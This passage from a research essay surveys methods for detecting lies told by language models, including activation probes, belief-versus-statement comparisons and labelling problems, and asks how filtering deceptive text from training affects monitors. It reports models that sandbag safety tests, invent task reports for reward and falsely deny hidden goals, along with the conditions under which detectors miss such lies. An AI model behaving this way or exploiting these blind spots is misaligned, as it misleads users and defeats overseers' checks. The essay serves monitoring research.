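The probe also worked on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers cautioned that this wasn't good enough for a robust defence. A high AUROC means that a detector is good at scoring deceptive statements higher than honest ones, but a company also has to choose the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold differently from the paper's method. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

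Training such a probe takes very little deceptive text. Anthropic built one in 2024 from the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the AI was doing something dangerous. It caught *sleeper agents*, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The probe's training data contained no scams, so filtering scams out of that data would not change the probe.

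Filtering the monitored model's own training text could make the probe less effective. An instruction to act like a deceptive person can produce distinctive activations only if the model has learned what deceptive people do. If a filter removed most of that knowledge, the honest and deceptive instructions might produce activations too similar for the probe to learn much from. The model could still learn from rewards to invent phone calls, as a model in an earlier experiment learned to invent ticket bookings. A probe trained on the model's limited concept of a deceptive person might miss these lies.

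Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, provide some indirect evidence. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text and added rewritten harmful text and refusals at different stages. One model got this material from the start, others got it after 20% or 60% of training, and another trained only on safe text. The earlier the material was added, the better probes could distinguish safe from harmful web text. The improvement was slight unless the harmful text carried warning tags, which made it larger. Li and colleagues' toxicity probes also became slightly more accurate when the model trained on toxic posts.

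These probes detected harmful content in text that a model was reading, not the model's own lies. The models that received the material earlier also received more of it, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Rathi and Radford's probes could still recognise medical words in models trained on almost no medicine, but the unfamiliar vocabulary may have made this easier, and a lie about a phone call wouldn't contain unfamiliar words.

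### Different lies, different probes

A model may also represent different kinds of deception differently. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes with many versions of the honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten sets of examples. Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is the highest average that choosing among them could give. Tests on artificial examples suggested that a developer who knew the kind of lie in advance could get similar gains by choosing a probe to match it.

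The largest gain came on questions that a model could answer correctly but had a reason to lie about. The original probe scored 0.374, so it usually rated the honest answer as more deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about being dishonest under pressure scored 0.697. Filtering might therefore weaken a model's representation of one kind of deception and leave another intact. An experiment that tested only obvious, instructed lies could miss this damage.

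Cooney and colleagues told 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four of their detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on models they had trained to lie. The table shows the median result for the three detectors that don't use the model's reasoning. The first is Apollo's probe. The second uses the model's activations when it answers the question "Did you lie?". The third looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" when asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

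| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored a trained lie higher than an honest answer 75% of the time, but its yes-or-no classifications were barely better than chance because the researchers had set the alarm threshold using ordinary conversations, and it no longer suited the model. Filtering could cause the same problem by shifting a probe's scores, even if the activations still contained useful information.

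In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data. They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood. They took most of the transcripts from existing collections and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Nearly all the falsehoods were contextual. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, comparing false denials of a goal the model had with true denials of goals it didn't have.

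The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two trained to believe something about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. The probe scored 0.93 on the mathematics model once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have believed that it had the goal when asked. The probes weren't clearly better than the simpler method of asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

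One model steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials when business customers asked about this goal, but only 2% of its denials when free customers asked. A probe can detect a belief only while the model holds it, and the model may not have believed it had the goal when talking to free customers.

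FIBS supports keeping labelled lies for training probes, but a developer could keep the lies in a collection separate from any pretraining data. However, all the monitored models had presumably learned about deception from ordinary pretraining text, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on a model that hadn't.

### Comparing what a model believes with what it says

A monitor can also look for contradictions between a model's beliefs and its statements. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses this approach to separate honesty from accuracy. Researchers ask a model a question neutrally, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, they count it as dishonest. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but honest. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

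If the answers are multiple-choice letters, a short program can compare them without using any information about lying. Filtering manipulative text should therefore do little harm to this kind of monitor. The monitored model must have learned the answer, and a filter would interfere with that only if it mistakenly deleted factual text.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used a version that doesn't require a second answer. After each answer, they asked the model how likely it was to be correct and how firmly the model could defend it. They called the first rating belief and the second commitment, and subtracted:

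gap = commitment − belief

If a model's belief in its claim about the phone call is 0.15 and its commitment to that claim is 0.75, the gap between them is 0.60. In deceptive answers, commitment tended to be higher than belief. In 78% of paired comparisons, people said they would be more likely to follow the deceptive answer with the higher commitment.

Low belief by itself detected deception better than the gap might suggest. Its best AUROC was 0.99 when the researchers had requested a false answer and 0.89 when the model misled people without such a request. Another language model supplied the deception labels, although it usually agreed with human labellers.

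The method depends on a model that may be lying to rate its beliefs honestly. The researchers tested models that others had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some of these models gave their false answers high belief ratings, which weakened detection. These models might have been lying about their beliefs or might have learned a reflex that didn't involve a belief.

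A monitor can miss a lie because it lacks the relevant fact. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models from Chinese developers 90 politically sensitive questions, and the models sometimes answered with official falsehoods. A monitor with the same censorship would probably accept those answers, however many stories about liars its training data included. The researchers used a Claude model to label the answers, and probes on the tested models' activations then separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The activations seemed to contain information that the models left out of their answers.

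In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a Claude model to follow coded instructions and deny knowing about them. Someone who couldn't read the code couldn't tell whether the denial was honest. Asking the model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across five tests. Using a version with extra honesty training as the classifier raised this to 0.88, and probes for truth did worse than either. In this study, the model's own knowledge was more useful than an outside monitor's knowledge of deceit.

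### Knowing when a model has lied

All these scores depend on someone having labelled the lies correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. They focus mainly on *strategic deception*, where an AI tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds by looking like a twig, but it doesn't plan to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be responding to the name.

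Researchers often get models to lie by giving them a role to play, but a model playing a liar may not be trying to deceive anyone. A prompt may also change what the model believes. A model that repeats a prompt's claim that a medicine is safe may have accepted the claim. When Hopkins and colleagues had a language model check their labels against the correct answers and other records, about a quarter of the labels changed.

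One way around these problems is to look for statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning or train models to lie on purpose. Smith and colleagues think such methods help but aren't enough, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

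Cooney and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking the model that supposedly assumed its user was a woman to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. It used the feminine forms, so the translation relied on the assumption the model had denied making.

Filtering would make such checks more important. Suppose a filtered model wrongly tells the clerk that a payment request is genuine. It may not have noticed the fraud, whereas an unfiltered model that had recognised the fraud would be lying if it gave the same answer. If researchers counted both answers as lies, a good detector would seem to miss more of the filtered model's lies.

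### Three possible remedies

A company could filter the training data for the model that talks to customers and train the monitor on everything. That would avoid the objection for a monitor that reads transcripts, but the company would have to pretrain two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one network. For each restricted subject, the method adds a small module to every layer. Training text on that subject always updates its modules, but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. The developer can then switch those modules off for the public model and leave them on for the monitor. Training one network that could serve as five different models cost a fifth as much as training five models on filtered data.

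The researchers tested this on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. They didn't test it on deception, which is harder to separate from other text. They met a similar difficulty in a smaller test, when they tried to isolate children's stories about deadlines, a common ingredient of fraud. With the deadline modules off, the model could still predict those stories as well as an ordinary model could after 61% of its training. Filtering the stories out of the training data gave a similar figure, 65%. Other stories presumably also teach a model how people behave when they are short of time.

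An unfiltered monitor also doesn't solve the problem for probes, because a probe reads the activations of the public model itself. If that model has no clear representation of deception, training a separate monitor on unfiltered text won't give it one. Switching on the missing modules in the public model would give the probe more to detect, but it would also restore the ability the developer wanted to remove.

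The developer could instead train a filtered monitor on labelled lies. When Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an unfiltered open model, this way, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model with a good prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests the model had learned surface features. Training on one kind of false claim about a model's abilities helped it detect another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. A filtered monitor would start with less knowledge of deception than Gemma, so it might generalise even worse.

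The developer could instead put descriptions of deception in the monitor's prompt. Hopkins and colleagues tried prompts with and without definitions of lying, but they emphasise the difference between asking a model "Did you lie?" and asking whether the AI in a transcript lied. The second question worked better for models of every size. Descriptions did seem to help Natarajan and colleagues' probes, which often worked better with instructions about a particular kind of dishonesty than with a general instruction to deceive. Both studies used models that already had plenty of examples to connect with a definition. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study could use biological information supplied in a prompt, but that was an easier task.

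Describing a known trick to the monitor is probably the best way to help it catch that trick. For example, its prompt could include a warning that agents sometimes report tasks they never did, and an instruction to check every claimed phone call against the log. Such descriptions would help less with a trick nobody had described.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could pretrain two models on the same amount of text, including deceptive material for only one of them. They would then test all four combinations of monitor and model being checked, to find out whether detection depends on the monitor's training text, the other model's, or both.

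| | Checking the unfiltered model | Checking the filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered monitor | The baseline | Shows the effect of filtering the monitored model |
| Filtered monitor | Shows the effect of filtering the monitor | Shows the effect of filtering both |

These combinations suit monitors that read transcripts. For a probe or a belief comparison, the researchers would mainly compare the two monitored models. They could also train a third model on text that kept descriptions of deception but not demonstrations of it, to test whether descriptions such as police explainers and victims' accounts are enough.

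Both monitored models would need to tell the same lies at about the same rate, or the filtered model might look safer only because it lied less. The researchers could reward both models for the same false reports, then use indirect questions to check that these were lies rather than mistakes. They would also need honest statements that resembled the lies, such as true reports of phone calls and true denials of hidden goals.

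Familiar lies would resemble the text that the filter removed, such as a false claim to have called a supplier. New lies would follow a pattern found in neither training set, perhaps a false denial about an instruction written in a code the researchers invented. The researchers would report each detector's AUROC and the share of lies it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. With only 1,000 honest statements, that threshold would depend on ten false alarms, so the test would need many more honest statements.

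Tice and colleagues have released a matched pair of models, one trained on unfiltered text and one trained with most text about AI removed, and suggest training probes on them. This would be an easy place to start, but their filter left most examples of human deception in the training data, and models this small might judge transcripts badly even without filtering. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether filtering does less damage as models improve.

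If only the filtered monitor did worse, a company could pair a filtered model with an unfiltered monitor. If probes did worse on the filtered model, that pairing wouldn't improve the probes, and the company would have to weigh a less manipulative model against one whose lies were easier to detect. If the filtered monitor missed familiar lies but caught new ones as well as the unfiltered monitor did, it would mainly have lost knowledge of particular tricks, which the company could describe in a prompt.
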